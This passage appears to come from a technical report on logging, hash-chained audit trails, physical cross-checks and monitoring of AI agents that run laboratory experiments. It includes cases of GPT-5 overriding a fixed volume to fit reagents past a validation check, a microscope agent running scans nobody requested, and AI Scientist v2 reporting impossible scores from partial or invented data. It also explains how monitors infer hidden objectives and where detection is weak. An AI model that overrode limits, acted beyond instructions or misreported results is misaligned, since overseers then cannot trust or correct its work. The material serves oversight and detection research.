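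Wong ran 1,445 trials on six tasks, from a simple classifier to training a small language model. The log recorded 242 crashes, 220 proposals that failed a check before running and 85 invalid configurations. Every trial had all five of its provenance identifiers, but the software generates them from the trial's own name, so a complete set doesn't prove that the files they refer to exist or are correct.

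Wong also compared 50 trials under the control plane with 50 in which the software logged only valid runs. The first log had all 50 trials, while the second was missing the 43 that failed. On one task, every trial without the control plane failed, so the log was empty, as it would be if nobody had run the campaign. Wong chose two tasks for their different failure rates, so 43 out of 50 is not an estimate of the share of trials that ordinary laboratories fail to log.

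Each record includes a fingerprint of the editable files as they stood before the trial. These fingerprints showed that 15 campaigns that should all have started from the same file had not. Wong reran all 15, and the rerun scripts deleted the old logs. The control plane never deletes a record, but these scripts ran outside it. Wong disclosed the deletion, which someone with something to hide would not have done.

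The study doesn't test whether such logs help people find errors. Wong suggests planting errors and timing reviewers as the next step.

### Chaining the entries

A hash chain makes deletions and alterations detectable. Each entry in the chain has a hash, a fingerprint that a program computes from the entry's data and the previous entry's hash.

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which take too long to work out by hand. To illustrate the idea, a toy rule can multiply the previous hash by 3, add 7 times the yield and keep the last two digits. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash.

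| Entry | Content | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Candidate C, yield 45% | 3 × 0 + 7 × 45 = 315 | 15 |
| 2 | Candidate B, yield 57% | 3 × 15 + 7 × 57 = 444 | 44 |
| 3 | Candidate E, yield 61% | 3 × 44 + 7 × 61 = 559 | 59 |

Suppose somebody changes the first yield to 65%. A reviewer who recomputes the first entry's hash gets 55, but the log has 15. The forger can replace the 15 with 55, but then the second entry's hash should be 64, and the log still has 44. If the forger changes that too, the third entry's hash is wrong, because it should now be 19.

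A forger who can rewrite the whole file can also recompute the rest of the chain, producing a consistent one that ends in 19. The chain therefore protects the log only if someone else has a copy of the original 59. A laboratory could send its latest hash every hour to an outside server where neither the agent nor the laboratory's staff can change it. Such a copy would also have exposed the deletion of Wong's 15 logs.

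The toy rule is easy to fool, because a yield of 145 would give the same hash as 45. SHA-256 covers every character of an entry, including the time and the author, and there is no publicly known practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

Removing an entry from the middle breaks the chain, as altering one does. Removing the last entry doesn't, because the first two entries still form a valid chain ending in 44. The outside copy reveals the loss only if the laboratory sent it after the third entry, so somebody could write and delete an entry within the same hour without being detected.

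A chain doesn't show whether an entry was true when it was written. If the agent writes 45% when the instrument measured 30%, the chain preserves the 45%. It also doesn't reveal events that were never logged, such as a reaction that somebody started from the machine's front panel. A marker file like Wong's helps with runs that start through the software. To catch the rest, a laboratory has to compare the log with physical evidence.

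### Checking the log against physical evidence

An unaltered log can still be wrong about what is in the vials. In one of VERID's tests, the protocol was supposed to halve the concentration of a dye at each of 11 steps, but the measured concentration fell by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8. The agent suspected poor mixing. A person watched the side-view video and found that the pipette tips were at the very bottom of the wells, where dense dye had collected, and that some were pressed against the floor. The commands specified the height of the tips, but not how that height would affect the dye.

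The simplest check is to compare the amount of reagent use recorded in the log with the amount that has left the bottle. VERID tracks volumes, but its model calculates many of them from commands, so the check needs an independent measurement, such as weighing the bottle.

Suppose the log records 100 doses of 12 µL (microlitres) of catalyst solution, or 1,200 µL in all. Delley and colleagues found that 12 µL doses from dry tips varied by 1.4% across eight pipetting channels, which is about 0.17 µL per dose. If these errors are random, they partly cancel, and the error in the total is

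0.17 × √100 = 1.7 µL

A calibration error doesn't cancel. If the pipette could be off by 1% in the same direction every time, that contributes 12 µL. Say the two weighings, before and after, contribute another 3 µL. The combined error is

√(1.7² + 12² + 3²) ≈ 12.5 µL

A common rule is to investigate any gap larger than twice the error, here 25 µL, which ordinary errors would exceed about once in twenty checks. Five unlogged doses would leave a gap of 60 µL, well above that threshold, but a single unlogged dose would leave only 12 µL and probably go unnoticed. The check can also reveal reactions that the agent logged but that never took place. Ten of these would leave the bottle 120 µL too full.

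Weighing the bottle after every ten doses makes a missing dose much easier to detect, because the calibration error builds up over fewer doses. The combined error falls to about 3.3 µL, less than a third of one dose.

This calculation assumes dry tips. In another of VERID's tests, the robot used the same tips to stir the dye before dispensing it, and the film left inside them added 4.9 µL to each 12 µL dose. If that happened on all 100 doses, the bottle would lose an extra 490 µL, about as much as 41 secret doses would take. A laboratory has to rule out such faults before it treats a gap as evidence against the agent.

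A separate program can recalculate each yield from the instrument's raw file and compare it with the reported one. The instrument's computer should hash the file as soon as it exists, before the agent can open it. Comparing the number of files with the number of logged measurements is also useful. If the instrument has produced 14 files and the log lists 12 measurements, somebody needs to explain the other two files.

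*RSI-Master* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar separation in a system whose agents train language models. Worker agents run the experiments, and reviewer agents check the workers' conclusions against both their summaries and the stored evidence. In the main comparison, none of the system's submissions involved hacking, such as altering the evaluation code or swapping in another model. The system also tightly restricts what workers can do, which may partly explain this result.

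The laboratory needs to record the lineage of each sample, meaning what went into it and where it has been, because a reagent balance shows only how much left the bottle. An agent could log a dose for candidate A but give it to candidate B, and the totals would still match. A yield for vial 12 should trace back to a measurement, a barcode scan at the instrument, a heating step and a set of doses, all in a feasible order. If a 30-minute reaction started at 14:09 and its result is stamped 14:20, at least one of those entries is wrong.

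### What the rules require

The rules in the table below require some of the protections described above, mostly in places that make or test medicines. None of them requires an autonomous laboratory to record why its agent chose an experiment. The table gives their status as of late 2026.

| Rule | Laboratories it reaches | Status | Reasons it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR Part 11 (US) | Those with electronic records that other FDA rules require | In force since 1997 | None in the audit-trail clause |
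| EU GMP Annex 11 | Those involved in manufacturing medicines | 2011 version in force, revision in draft | For changes to data |
| EU GMP Annex 22 | The same, where they use AI in critical applications | Draft | Factors behind a model's outputs, during testing |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Those with high-risk AI systems, unless solely for research | Part of a 2024 law | None |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Any that adopt it | Final draft in June | None in the published scope |

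Part 11, the US Food and Drug Administration's rule on electronic records, requires secure, time-stamped audit trails that a computer generates whenever an operator creates, changes or deletes a record, and a change must not hide the earlier value (eCFR). Buta, on the blog of the pharmaceutical engineering society ISPE, calls this audit-trail requirement one of the most poorly implemented in the field. The software company eLeaP explains that the rule applies only when some other FDA rule requires the record. It normally covers a laboratory that tests batches of a drug, but not a university group looking for better catalysts. The FDA also exercises discretion in enforcing some of the audit-trail provisions, according to IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2025).

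Inspectors often judge records by the ALCOA principles: attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. ALCOA+ adds complete, consistent, enduring and available. These principles are not law, but they suit autonomous laboratories well. An attributable record would identify the agent and its version. A reason that the agent wrote after seeing the result would not be contemporaneous. Alstrup (2024), a Danish medicines inspector, compares electronic records without a validated audit trail to records written with a rubber-tipped pencil.

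Annex 11 covers computer systems in the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice. The 2025 draft revision, *Annex 11*, comes from the European Medicines Agency's inspectors and PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates. It would stop ordinary users from editing alarm logs and would ban shared accounts, except for read-only access. According to ProPharma's *Annex 11 2011 Version vs. Annex 11 2025 Draft Version*, people should document their reasons for changing data under the current version, and the draft would require the system to prompt them for a reason each time. A chemist who corrected a yield from 30% to 45% would therefore have to give a reason, but nobody would have to explain why the agent ran that reaction.

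PIC/S's draft *Annex 22*, on artificial intelligence, comes closer to requiring reasons, since it would have companies record which features of the data contributed to a model's decisions during testing. However, it covers only models that don't learn during use and that always give the same output for the same input. It says that language models shouldn't be used in critical manufacturing applications. The same seems to apply to a Bayesian optimiser, which refits its surrogate model after every result. Both main kinds of agent would then be barred from critical work, and the annex would offer little guidance on their logs.

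That could still change. GMP Publishing reports that many commenters on the draft opposed a blanket ban on particular technologies. *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (European Medicines Agency, 2026) schedules the final texts of both annexes to reach the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026. Pharmaceutical Online reports that Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November.

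Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, which probably covers most agents in autonomous laboratories. Choosing experiments also isn't on the act's list of high-risk uses. An agent might still qualify as high-risk if it also served as a safety component of a machine. A product sold for other purposes as well as research would have a weaker claim to the exemption. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them.

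ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging events in AI systems. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that it had reached its final draft by June, while a European companion, prEN 18229-1, was at an earlier stage of consultation. The international standard will provide common requirements and an information model for events, according to the summary in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)*. The European standard covers how to decide which events to log, according to the German engineering association VDE. Both are voluntary, although following the European one should eventually count as evidence of compliance with the EU AI Act.

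Le Cong, a Stanford researcher who co-founded the laboratory AI project LabOS, told GEN that it is still unclear how companies should preserve and report AI's part in experiments when they apply to regulators. For now, a laboratory that wants a record of its agent's reasons has to set its own rule requiring one.

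## What the logs of real campaigns show

Several groups have published enough about their campaigns for an outsider to review them as a monitor would. No one has reported that any of the agents was hiding an aim, so the odd patterns in these records are useful mainly for showing what could set off a false alarm and which records would explain it.

### GPT-5 and the cost of a protein

In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks published a campaign in which the language model GPT-5 designed experiments for Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes the work. The experiments used cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals instead of in living cells. The assigned objective was to minimize the cost per gram of one protein, which is easy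 to measure because it glows green. The benchmark was $698 per gram, from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford. GPT-5's cheapest recipe cost $422 per gram and gave 27% more protein per litre.

Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty told Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, that people chose the objective and the limits and GPT-5 worked out the details of the designs. Each design filled a plate of 384 small wells with up to 78 recipes, four copies of each, plus controls. GPT-5 submitted each design as a structured file. A validation schema, which is a program containing the rules for a valid design, checked the layout, the number of copies, and whether the reagents were available and their volumes permitted. Other software then turned the file into instructions for the robots.

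The campaign ran in six rounds, numbered from 0.

| Round | Plates | Recipes | How the team picked among valid designs | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | Critique by another language model | GPT-5 had no earlier results |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Critique by another language model | Results of round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Critique by another language model | Some reagents that GPT-5 had suggested |
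| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | At random | Web access, a computer, the Stanford paper, more data, new DNA and cell extract |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | At random | Results of round 3 |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Rubric written by experts | The rubric |

The fourth column matters to a monitor because GPT-5 generated about twice as many designs as the laboratory needed. Some failed validation, and the team chose among the rest. In the first three rounds, a language model playing the head of a laboratory criticised each design and its justification. In round 5 the team graded GPT-5's reasoning against a rubric that rewarded thorough analysis and varied recipes. If the recipes in round 5 were more varied than before, the rubric could be the reason, and GPT-5's own preferences might not have changed at all. To separate the two, a monitor would need the designs that lost as well as the ones that ran, with their scores. (The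 critic's scores weren't obviously useful for finding good recipes. The best ones came from designs with both high and low scores, and costs also fell in the rounds without scoring.)

The biggest improvement came in round 3, when several things changed at once. GPT-5 gained web access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the benchmark it was trying to beat. It also began to receive details such as reagent lot numbers, dispensing errors and actual incubation times. Until then it had seen only protein yields, although incubation intended to last 20 hours could take 30 when the laboratory was busy. Ginkgo's staff had meanwhile improved the DNA and the cell extract. Nobody tested these changes one at a time, so neither the results nor a perfect log could show how much each contributed. But a log that records the changes can keep a monitor from mistaking a sudden change in GPT-5's recipes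 for a change in its aim.

### What the notebook entries add

GPT-5 also wrote laboratory notebook entries describing how it analysed the earlier results, which results it described as surprising and what it proposed to test next. An example entry explains why each reagent is present or absent. The stated reasons are fairly full, but they apply to a plate as a whole, not to each of its 78 recipes.

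The dates on GPT-5's notebook entries and on the files it received help show where its ideas came from. One important idea was to replace nucleotide triphosphates, which are expensive building blocks of RNA, with cheaper monophosphates. The Stanford group had cut costs partly through this swap, and GPT-5 made more use of its newly added reagents in round 3, just after it received the Stanford paper. A monitor with only the plate designs might therefore conclude that GPT-5 had copied the swap, but GPT-5 had proposed monophosphates in its notebook before it had the paper. Nicotinamide, however, may well have come from the paper. It is in the Stanford recipe and in all of GPT-5's best ones, but GPT-5 had left it off its ranked list of reagents to add.

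Ginkgo's staff also acted on what GPT-5 wrote in the notebook. Early entries said that copies of the same recipe gave very different yields, with a typical spread of more than 40% of the average. The staff changed several stock solutions, and the median spread fell to 17%. Some of the new stocks were more dilute, so the volumes in the log can be misleading. If a stock is half as concentrated, GPT-5 has to add twice as much to get the same mixture, and the log would show it doubling its use of a reagent when the recipe hadn't changed.

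### The two totals

Smith and colleagues report 480 plates and 29,527 distinct recipes for the six rounds, and more than 580 plates and 36,000 recipes for the whole project. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) attributes the larger figures to the six rounds, but the plates in the table above add up to 480. So about 100 plates and 6,500 recipes were run outside the six rounds.

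The paper doesn't itemise these extra plates. Some could be follow-up tests, because the team repeated the best recipes in larger wells and tubes. However, 6,500 recipes on 100 plates is about 65 per plate, close to the average of 62 in the rounds. Plates used to retest a few good recipes would have held far fewer recipes each, so most of the extra plates were probably ordinary screening plates that the team didn't count.

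There is also a smaller gap of 1,519 between the recipes in the table, which add up to 28,008, and the overall total of 29,527. Recipes that appear in more than one round can't explain it, since counting them once would make the overall total smaller than the sum. The figures for some rounds may include only recipes whose results went back to GPT-5.

This is the same bookkeeping problem as in Wong's machine-learning trials, where a log of valid runs left out most of what had happened. None of it suggests that anyone hid results. A monitor with a full list of plates and a status for each could account for the difference in minutes.

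### Two flawed plates

Smith and colleagues found fundamental flaws in only two of the 480 plates, both of which had passed the validation schema. The low rate is encouraging, but it excludes the designs that failed validation and never ran, so it is weak evidence of how often GPT-5 made mistakes.

On the first plate, GPT-5 tried to override a required volume. Every reaction was supposed to total 20 µL, made up as follows:

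5 µL cell extract + 2 µL DNA + 2 µL base buffer + 11 µL other reagents = 20 µL

GPT-5 wanted more room for the other reagents. Suppose it asked for 12 µL of them and entered 1 µL for the buffer. The total would still be 20 µL in the file, but the laboratory adds 2 µL of buffer to every well regardless, so the real reaction would be 21 µL. (The 12 is invented, since the paper doesn't give the actual volumes.)

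A monitor would have good reason to flag this plate, because the agent had altered a fixed quantity to make a forbidden mixture appear to satisfy the rules, as an agent evading a limit would. But the change may have been innocent, since more reagents might have lowered the cost and the schema allowed it. The fairer interpretation depends on whether GPT-5's instructions said that the buffer volume was fixed and whether it mentioned the override in its notebook. The team then added a rule to the schema that rejects such designs, so evidence of any further attempt by GPT-5 would be found only in the rejected files.

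The second plate came from a bug in code GPT-5 wrote to convert nanolitres to microlitres. The code divided by a million instead of a thousand, so an intended 500 nL would become 0.0005 µL instead of 0.5 µL. In the resulting design, GPT-5 had added no reagents except glucose and ribose to any well, and the plate produced no protein.

This plate looks much worse than the first, judged by its recipes alone. No agent trying to make cheap protein would fill a plate with sugar, so a monitor that compared the recipes with the assigned objective would give that choice an extremely low probability. The script that produced the file makes the cause plain. The notebook entry would also help if it described a normal set of recipes, because the mismatch would suggest that something went wrong between the plan and the file. It would be weaker evidence than the script, since an agent that wanted to waste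 a plate could write the same entry.

### Did GPT-5 use the new reagents sparingly?

The published accounts differ on how GPT-5 used new reagents. It had suggested so many in its notebook that the team asked it to rank them, then bought those that were commercially available. Smith and colleagues report that it used the new ones "relatively sparingly" in round 2. But Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, recalls in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* that when the team gave GPT-5 new reagents, "it tried to squeeze in as many as it possibly could", and that it set the amount of water to a negative number to make them fit.

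Jiao is probably describing the first flawed plate, although she mentions water and the paper mentions buffer. Either trick makes the sum come out right. In that case both accounts could be true, because one is about a whole round and the other about a single design. Suppose one of the 64 plates in round 2 had an average of 12 new reagents per recipe and the other 63 had an average of one. The average for the round would be

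(12 + 63) / 64 ≈ 1.2

which is sparing, even though one plate was crammed. It is also possible that the crammed plate belongs to round 3, when GPT-5 used the new reagents more freely. The paper doesn't date it.

The accounts also differ on when staff noticed the problem. Scientific American reports that Ginkgo's staff noticed the impossible volume and ran the experiments anyway, at a slightly larger total volume. The paper says the team discovered both flawed plates after they had run. If the magazine is right, a person knowingly accepted the deviation, and the log should contain that decision. A count of new reagents per recipe and a time-stamped record of who released the plate would resolve both disagreements. Even honest recollections, given months later, can't do this reliably.

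### Twelve refusals in Toronto

The Toronto campaign was much smaller, but Liu and colleagues published more of what the agent did. The agent searched for the oxidant (a chemical that drives the reaction) that made the most dye. The table groups the 12 requests that the software refused or deferred by type, and the last column gives what a monitor might suspect from each type of refusal alone.

| Reason for the refusal | Number | What it could be mistaken for |
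|---|---|---|
| The researcher hadn't yet switched on permission to act | 1 | Acting without authority |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | Seeking a second set of limits |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | Competing for control of the instrument |
| The agent had repeated an identical call | 3 | Trying to wear down a safeguard |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Favouring one well |
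| The queue was full | 1 | Overloading the instrument |

All 12 refusals happened in the first 52 minutes, while the researcher and the agent were still setting things up. Each came with an error message, and the agent changed its approach. For example, when another session had the instrument, the agent resubmitted the wells one at a time. Early refusals that then stop are more consistent with an agent learning to use the software than with one that keeps asking for something off limits.

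The researcher later sent no messages for 8 hours and 27 minutes. In that time the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results, and none of its requests were refused. This is weak evidence of how the agent behaves when nobody is watching, because the researcher could have been looking at the live display without typing anything, and the agent had no obvious reason to rule that out. The absence of refusals shows only that the requests passed the checks, which cover matters such as the budget and the approved measurement method. A biased choice among permitted wells would have passed them all.

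The count of 12 doesn't include a rejection that occurred after someone exported the log. After the last measurement, the researcher asked the agent to requeue two failed wells. The agent resubmitted one, and the software rejected it because a person was operating the instrument directly.

### A budget change and an unexplained repeat

The researcher's change to the Toronto budget, described earlier, would look alarming in an incomplete log, because an agent that had secretly raised its own limit from 20 injections (each one measurement of one sample) to 30 would leave the same trace. With the researcher's message and the identity of whoever edited the record, a reviewer could tell who had raised the limit.

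A simple budget check would have missed the change, because the campaign used exactly 20 injections, which was within both limits. The instrument also recorded 12 other injections, 11 from before the approval and one blank run. A monitor comparing the raw files with the campaign's ledger would therefore find 12 extra files and need the earlier records to explain them.

The agent also measured three wells again: B2, E2 and F2. B2 seemed to be a failed transfer and F2 a poor sample, so those repeats make sense. Liu and colleagues don't explain the E2 repeat. E2 contained potassium permanganate, the top-ranked oxidant, and extra measurements for a favoured candidate can bias a ranking. One repeat is far too little to show a bias, and here it couldn't have changed the winner. The best permanganate well made about 12 times as much dye as the best well of any other oxidant, and a separate analysis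 in the instrument maker's software agreed. If the results were closer, a monitor would want to read the agent's note on E2.

### How the budget changed the search

The replays on archived measurements are a better guide to which wells the agent would choose freely. Liu and colleagues ran 23 replays with Claude Opus 5, giving the agent the data for a well only after it selected that well.

With one or two injections, the agent never found the best well. With four, it found it in two runs out of three, and with eight or more, in every run. It never named a well as the best without having measured it. The run mentioned earlier is the puzzling one. The agent had enough budget for all 28 wells and went through them in sequence instead of trying promising ones first, reaching the best at the 21st injection.

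Testing the best well 21st is weak evidence by itself, because in a random order the best of 28 wells would come 21st or later 29% of the time (8 in 28). The sequence is much stronger evidence, because a search guided by chemistry would hardly ever follow the layout of the plate. So the agent did search differently, but it is less clear whether it departed from its objective.

The prompt asked the agent to find the best amount of each of the six oxidants and rank them, which is easier with more measurements, but it also told the agent to "minimize injections" and skip any well whose outcome the data had already established. Working through the plate serves the first aim and neglects the second. A monitor who knew only that the agent was looking for the best well would call the run inefficient, and one who knew only about the instruction to save injections might call it disobedient. Given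 the whole prompt, the run looks more like a debatable compromise. Liu and colleagues suggest that the agent prefers broad coverage when measurements are plentiful. That fits the result, but they had planned three runs at this budget and did only one, to save money.

A baseline should come from campaigns with similar budgets. A monitor calibrated on the runs with 8 or 12 injections would have flagged the run with 28 almost immediately.

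### When the cause is physical

Sometimes the software's records contain no trace of what caused an error. The biotechnology company Genentech tried the Model Hardware Standard on a routine test of how much protein a sample contains. The test used a liquid-handling robot, a robotic arm and a plate reader, with Claude as the agent. During the trial, according to Anthropic, Claude needed the researchers' help to recognise errors caused by foam.

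Anthropic hasn't published the log, but it might show the robot reporting an error, the agent editing its code and trying again, and the same error returning. The agent was pursuing the right goal with a wrong belief about the cause of the error, but a monitor might conclude that it prioritized fixing software over measuring protein. A camera image of the foam or the researchers' message would distinguish between these explanations.

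In *Navigating the path to autonomy*, Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues (2026) describe similar problems in a battery laboratory at Argonne National Laboratory. In one test, dew formed on the seal of a plate within two hours and distorted the optical measurements. In another, air leaked through the sealing film and gradually bleached the samples from the top down. The paper is about getting the experiments to work, not about an agent's choices. But if an agent had been choosing solvents from those data, it might have avoided good ones, and its log would have contained sensible reasons based on bad measurements.

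### Microscope agents that did too much

In the cases so far, a monitor needed more than the commands to clear the agent of suspicion. *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (Mandal, Soni and colleagues, 2025) includes a log in which the agent clearly did depart from its instructions. The team tested four language models on 100 tasks with an atomic force microscope. In one task, the user asked the agent to select a different cantilever (the tiny arm that carries the microscope's tip) in the software. GPT-4o did that, then looked up and ran the code that brings the tip to the surface, followed by the code that starts a scan. The user had asked for neither, and moving the tip is potentially risky.

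Mandal and colleagues call this behaviour "sleepwalking" and suggest that the agents act from memory instead of following the instruction. The standing prompt could have contributed. It said to capture an image by setting the parameters, approaching the surface if directed to and then scanning, so GPT-4o might have continued through the sequence after completing the first step. The log contains no reasons between the commands, so we can't confirm this from it.

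The user's request and the list of commands are enough to detect the problem. The agent reported all three actions in its final message, which is evidence against concealment. An agent with a hidden reason to scan the sample would more likely have mentioned only the cantilever.

How often this happened is uncertain. Mandal and colleagues report instruction errors in 15% of GPT-4o's attempts, but their four error categories add up to 38.3%, not the stated total of 29%. The models are also from 2024 or earlier, so the rate may not apply to current agents. The check takes little effort, and any laboratory that logs requests and commands together could run it.

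### How much do logs help?

The best measurement of how much logs help detect faults comes from computational research rather than a laboratory. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two systems that carry out machine-learning studies and write papers about them. They used a language model to detect four kinds of fault, such as leaking test data into training or reporting only the most favourable results. They tested it on 200 projects for each kind, half of them faulty.

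| What the detector could read | Accuracy | Faulty projects flagged | Sound projects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 51.4% | 47.0% | 44.3% |
| Paper, logs and code | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

Given only the paper, the detector did about as well as chance. It did much better with the logs and code, but the published comparison adds both at once, so it doesn't show how much each helped. Some faults were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so Luo and colleagues inserted them by hand and edited the logs to match. Faults that arise naturally could be harder to find, and an agent trying to hide one might not leave logs that match it so consistently.

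The 30% false-alarm rate would be a serious problem in practice. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 laboratory campaigns had a fault and the detector performed equally well. It would flag 39 of the faulty campaigns and 285 of the 950 sound ones, so only about one flag in eight would be correct.

In one test, Luo and colleagues secretly mislabeled 20% of the test data, so a valid method should have scored about 80% at most. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in two runs. It had used only part of the data or made up its own, and the resulting papers sometimes didn't say so. A chemist could use the same kind of check, since a reported yield of 120% has to be wrong whatever the agent wrote about it, and could then use the code and logs to find out why.

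The second system, Agent Laboratory, had to choose four datasets from a list of 20. In 82.4% of the runs where it made a choice, it took the first four on the list. Luo and colleagues shuffled the list each time, so they could tell that the system was responding to position. If the order had been fixed, the system would have seemed to prefer four particular datasets. Similarly, if an agent always picked the first three catalysts on a fixed list, a monitor could mistake this for a strong preference for those catalysts. A log should therefore keep the options in the order the agent received them, and a laboratory that can shuffle them should probably do so.

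The table below collects the main anomalies from these campaigns, with the record that would have settled each one or come closest.

| Campaign | Anomaly | Cause | Field that would have settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | A required buffer volume was changed | GPT-5 made room for more reagents, and the schema allowed it | Full prompt and the stated reason for that plate |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | A plate with only glucose and ribose added | Unit-conversion bug | Exact version of the agent's code |
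| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | Sudden improvement in round 3 | New tools, data, paper, DNA and cell extract | Dated evidence and human interventions, which still couldn't separate the effects |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | About 100 plates outside the six rounds | Not explained | A list of every plate, with its purpose and status |
| Toronto | Twelve refusals in 52 minutes | Mostly routine conflicts during set-up | Rejected requests with their error messages |
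| Toronto | Limit of 30 injections in place of the approved 20 | The researcher's request, which the interface couldn't handle | Author of the change and the researcher's message |
| Toronto replays | Wells measured in sequence | Probably the generous budget | Budget and full prompt |
| Genentech | Foaming errors treated as software bugs | The agent misread a physical fault | Camera images and the researchers' guidance |
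| Microscope | Tip movement and scan that nobody requested | Unknown, perhaps a familiar routine | User's request to detect it, and a reason for each command to explain it |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Scores above the possible maximum | Partial or invented data | Code and data used in each run |
| Agent Laboratory | The same positions chosen again and again | Response to the order of the list | Options in the order shown |

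## Inferring an objective from the experiments chosen

In the campaigns above, somebody noticed an odd choice and then looked for the record that explained it. A monitor could also take the whole series of choices and work out which objective would make it most probable. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning because it infers a reward from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds behaviour that earns it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, proposed it partly as a way to find out what a natural system is optimising.

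Autonomous laboratories seem well suited to this kind of inference, since a good log lists the options and the evidence behind every choice. But most of the results below come from theory, computer simulations or experiments with people, so applying them to laboratory agents is an extrapolation.

### A model of noisy choice

Agents don't always pick the experiment that best serves their objective. A language model's output is partly random, for example, and an optimiser may find only an approximate maximum of its acquisition function. The usual model therefore makes better experiments more probable, without making the best one certain:

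P(a_t | h_t, R) = exp(β × V_R(a_t, h_t)) / Σ exp(β × V_R(a, h_t))

The symbols are as follows:

- a_t and h_t are, as before, the experiment chosen at step t and the history up to then
- R is the objective under consideration
- V_R(a, h_t) is the value of experiment a under that objective, given the history
- β, which is zero or more, measures how consistently the agent picks high-value experiments
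- exp is the exponential function
- Σ adds up the terms for every experiment a in the feasible set A(h_t), so that the probabilities sum to 1

The value has to include what the agent could learn from an experiment, or exploration would look like a mistake. For an optimiser, the acquisition score can serve as the value. In the earlier example with w = 2, candidates A, B and C scored 64, 71 and 80. The table shows how often each would be chosen under the model.

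| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 25% | 62% |
| 1 | almost 0% | 0.01% | 99.99% |

Suppose a rival objective, such as saving solvent, gives the same candidates 80, 70 and 60. With β = 0.1, an agent pursuing the rival would pick C only 9% of the time. Picking C is about seven times as probable under the assigned objective as under the rival.

The model treats mistakes as random, but often they aren't. An agent might fail to plan ahead, use up a scarce reagent in the first week, and be unable to finish a comparison in the second. Because the model allows only for random mistakes, it would infer that the agent cared little about the comparison. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) instead models the agent as a planner that looks only a limited distance ahead. Its method can infer a goal even from a plan that backtracks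 or fails completely.

It is also unclear how well the noisy-choice model describes language models. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted it to an agent in a simulated grid world, where the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They used 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b, each a choice among four directions, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. On decisions kept out of the fitting, the noisy-choice model predicted 45.2% of the moves the agent made after reasoning and 29.2% of those it had to make without reasoning.

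The same method did much better when Okcu and colleagues trained it on the moves of a planning program, so the poor result is probably due more to the agent than to the method. Okcu and colleagues could also read the agent's internal activations, which a laboratory that rents a commercial model usually can't. The percentages may not carry over to laboratories, because choosing a chemical reaction is very different from choosing a direction. A laboratory should therefore check how well the method predicts its agent's choices in ordinary campaigns before using it to judge a suspicious one.

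### Updating the odds

To compare two objectives, the monitor starts with some odds and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio after each choice:

new odds = old odds × P(a_t | h_t, R1) / P(a_t | h_t, R0)

Here R0 is the assigned objective, R1 is the rival, and the odds are those in favour of the rival.

Suppose the assigned objective is to find a good catalyst cheaply, and the monitor records only whether each experiment falls in a low-cost region of the search space. It estimates from earlier campaigns that 70% of experiments should fall there under this objective. The figure would be 40% under a rival objective that ignores cost.

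| | Inside the region | Outside the region |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the assigned objective | 70% | 30% |
| Probability under the rival | 40% | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.57 | 2 |

A choice inside the region multiplies the rival's odds by 0.57, and one outside doubles them. If the odds start even and six of the first ten choices fall outside, they become

0.57⁴ × 2⁶ ≈ 6.8

or about 7 to 1 in favour of the rival. That would be worth a look, but it is hardly proof.

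Logarithms show how long the monitor would typically have to wait, because they turn the repeated multiplication into addition. If the agent really is pursuing the rival objective, the average change in the logarithm of the odds is

0.4 × ln(0.57) + 0.6 × ln(2) ≈ 0.192 per choice

Odds of 99 to 1 have a logarithm of about 4.6, and 4.6 / 0.192 is about 24 choices.

Similar objectives take far more choices to tell apart. If the rival would put 60% of its choices in the low-cost region instead of 40%, the two ratios become 0.86 and 1.33. The average gain falls to about 0.0226 per choice, and reaching 99 to 1 takes about 200 choices. Shrinking the difference between the objectives to a third, from 30 percentage points to 10, makes the number of choices needed more than eight times as large. The Toronto campaign had only 20 injections, so a monitor using only this measure would have had almost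 no chance of detecting such a rival.

These figures are averages, and chance can change the odds considerably. After 24 choices, the odds are 213 to 1 if nine fell inside the region but only 61 to 1 if ten did. Starting at even odds is also generous to the rival. If the monitor expects one campaign in 100 to have this problem, the odds start at 1 to 99 and the average wait doubles to about 48 choices.

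A fixed 70% is also a simplification. The right percentage can change at every step as the agent learns and reagents run out, so a careful monitor would recompute it from the history each time.

### Why batches break the calculation

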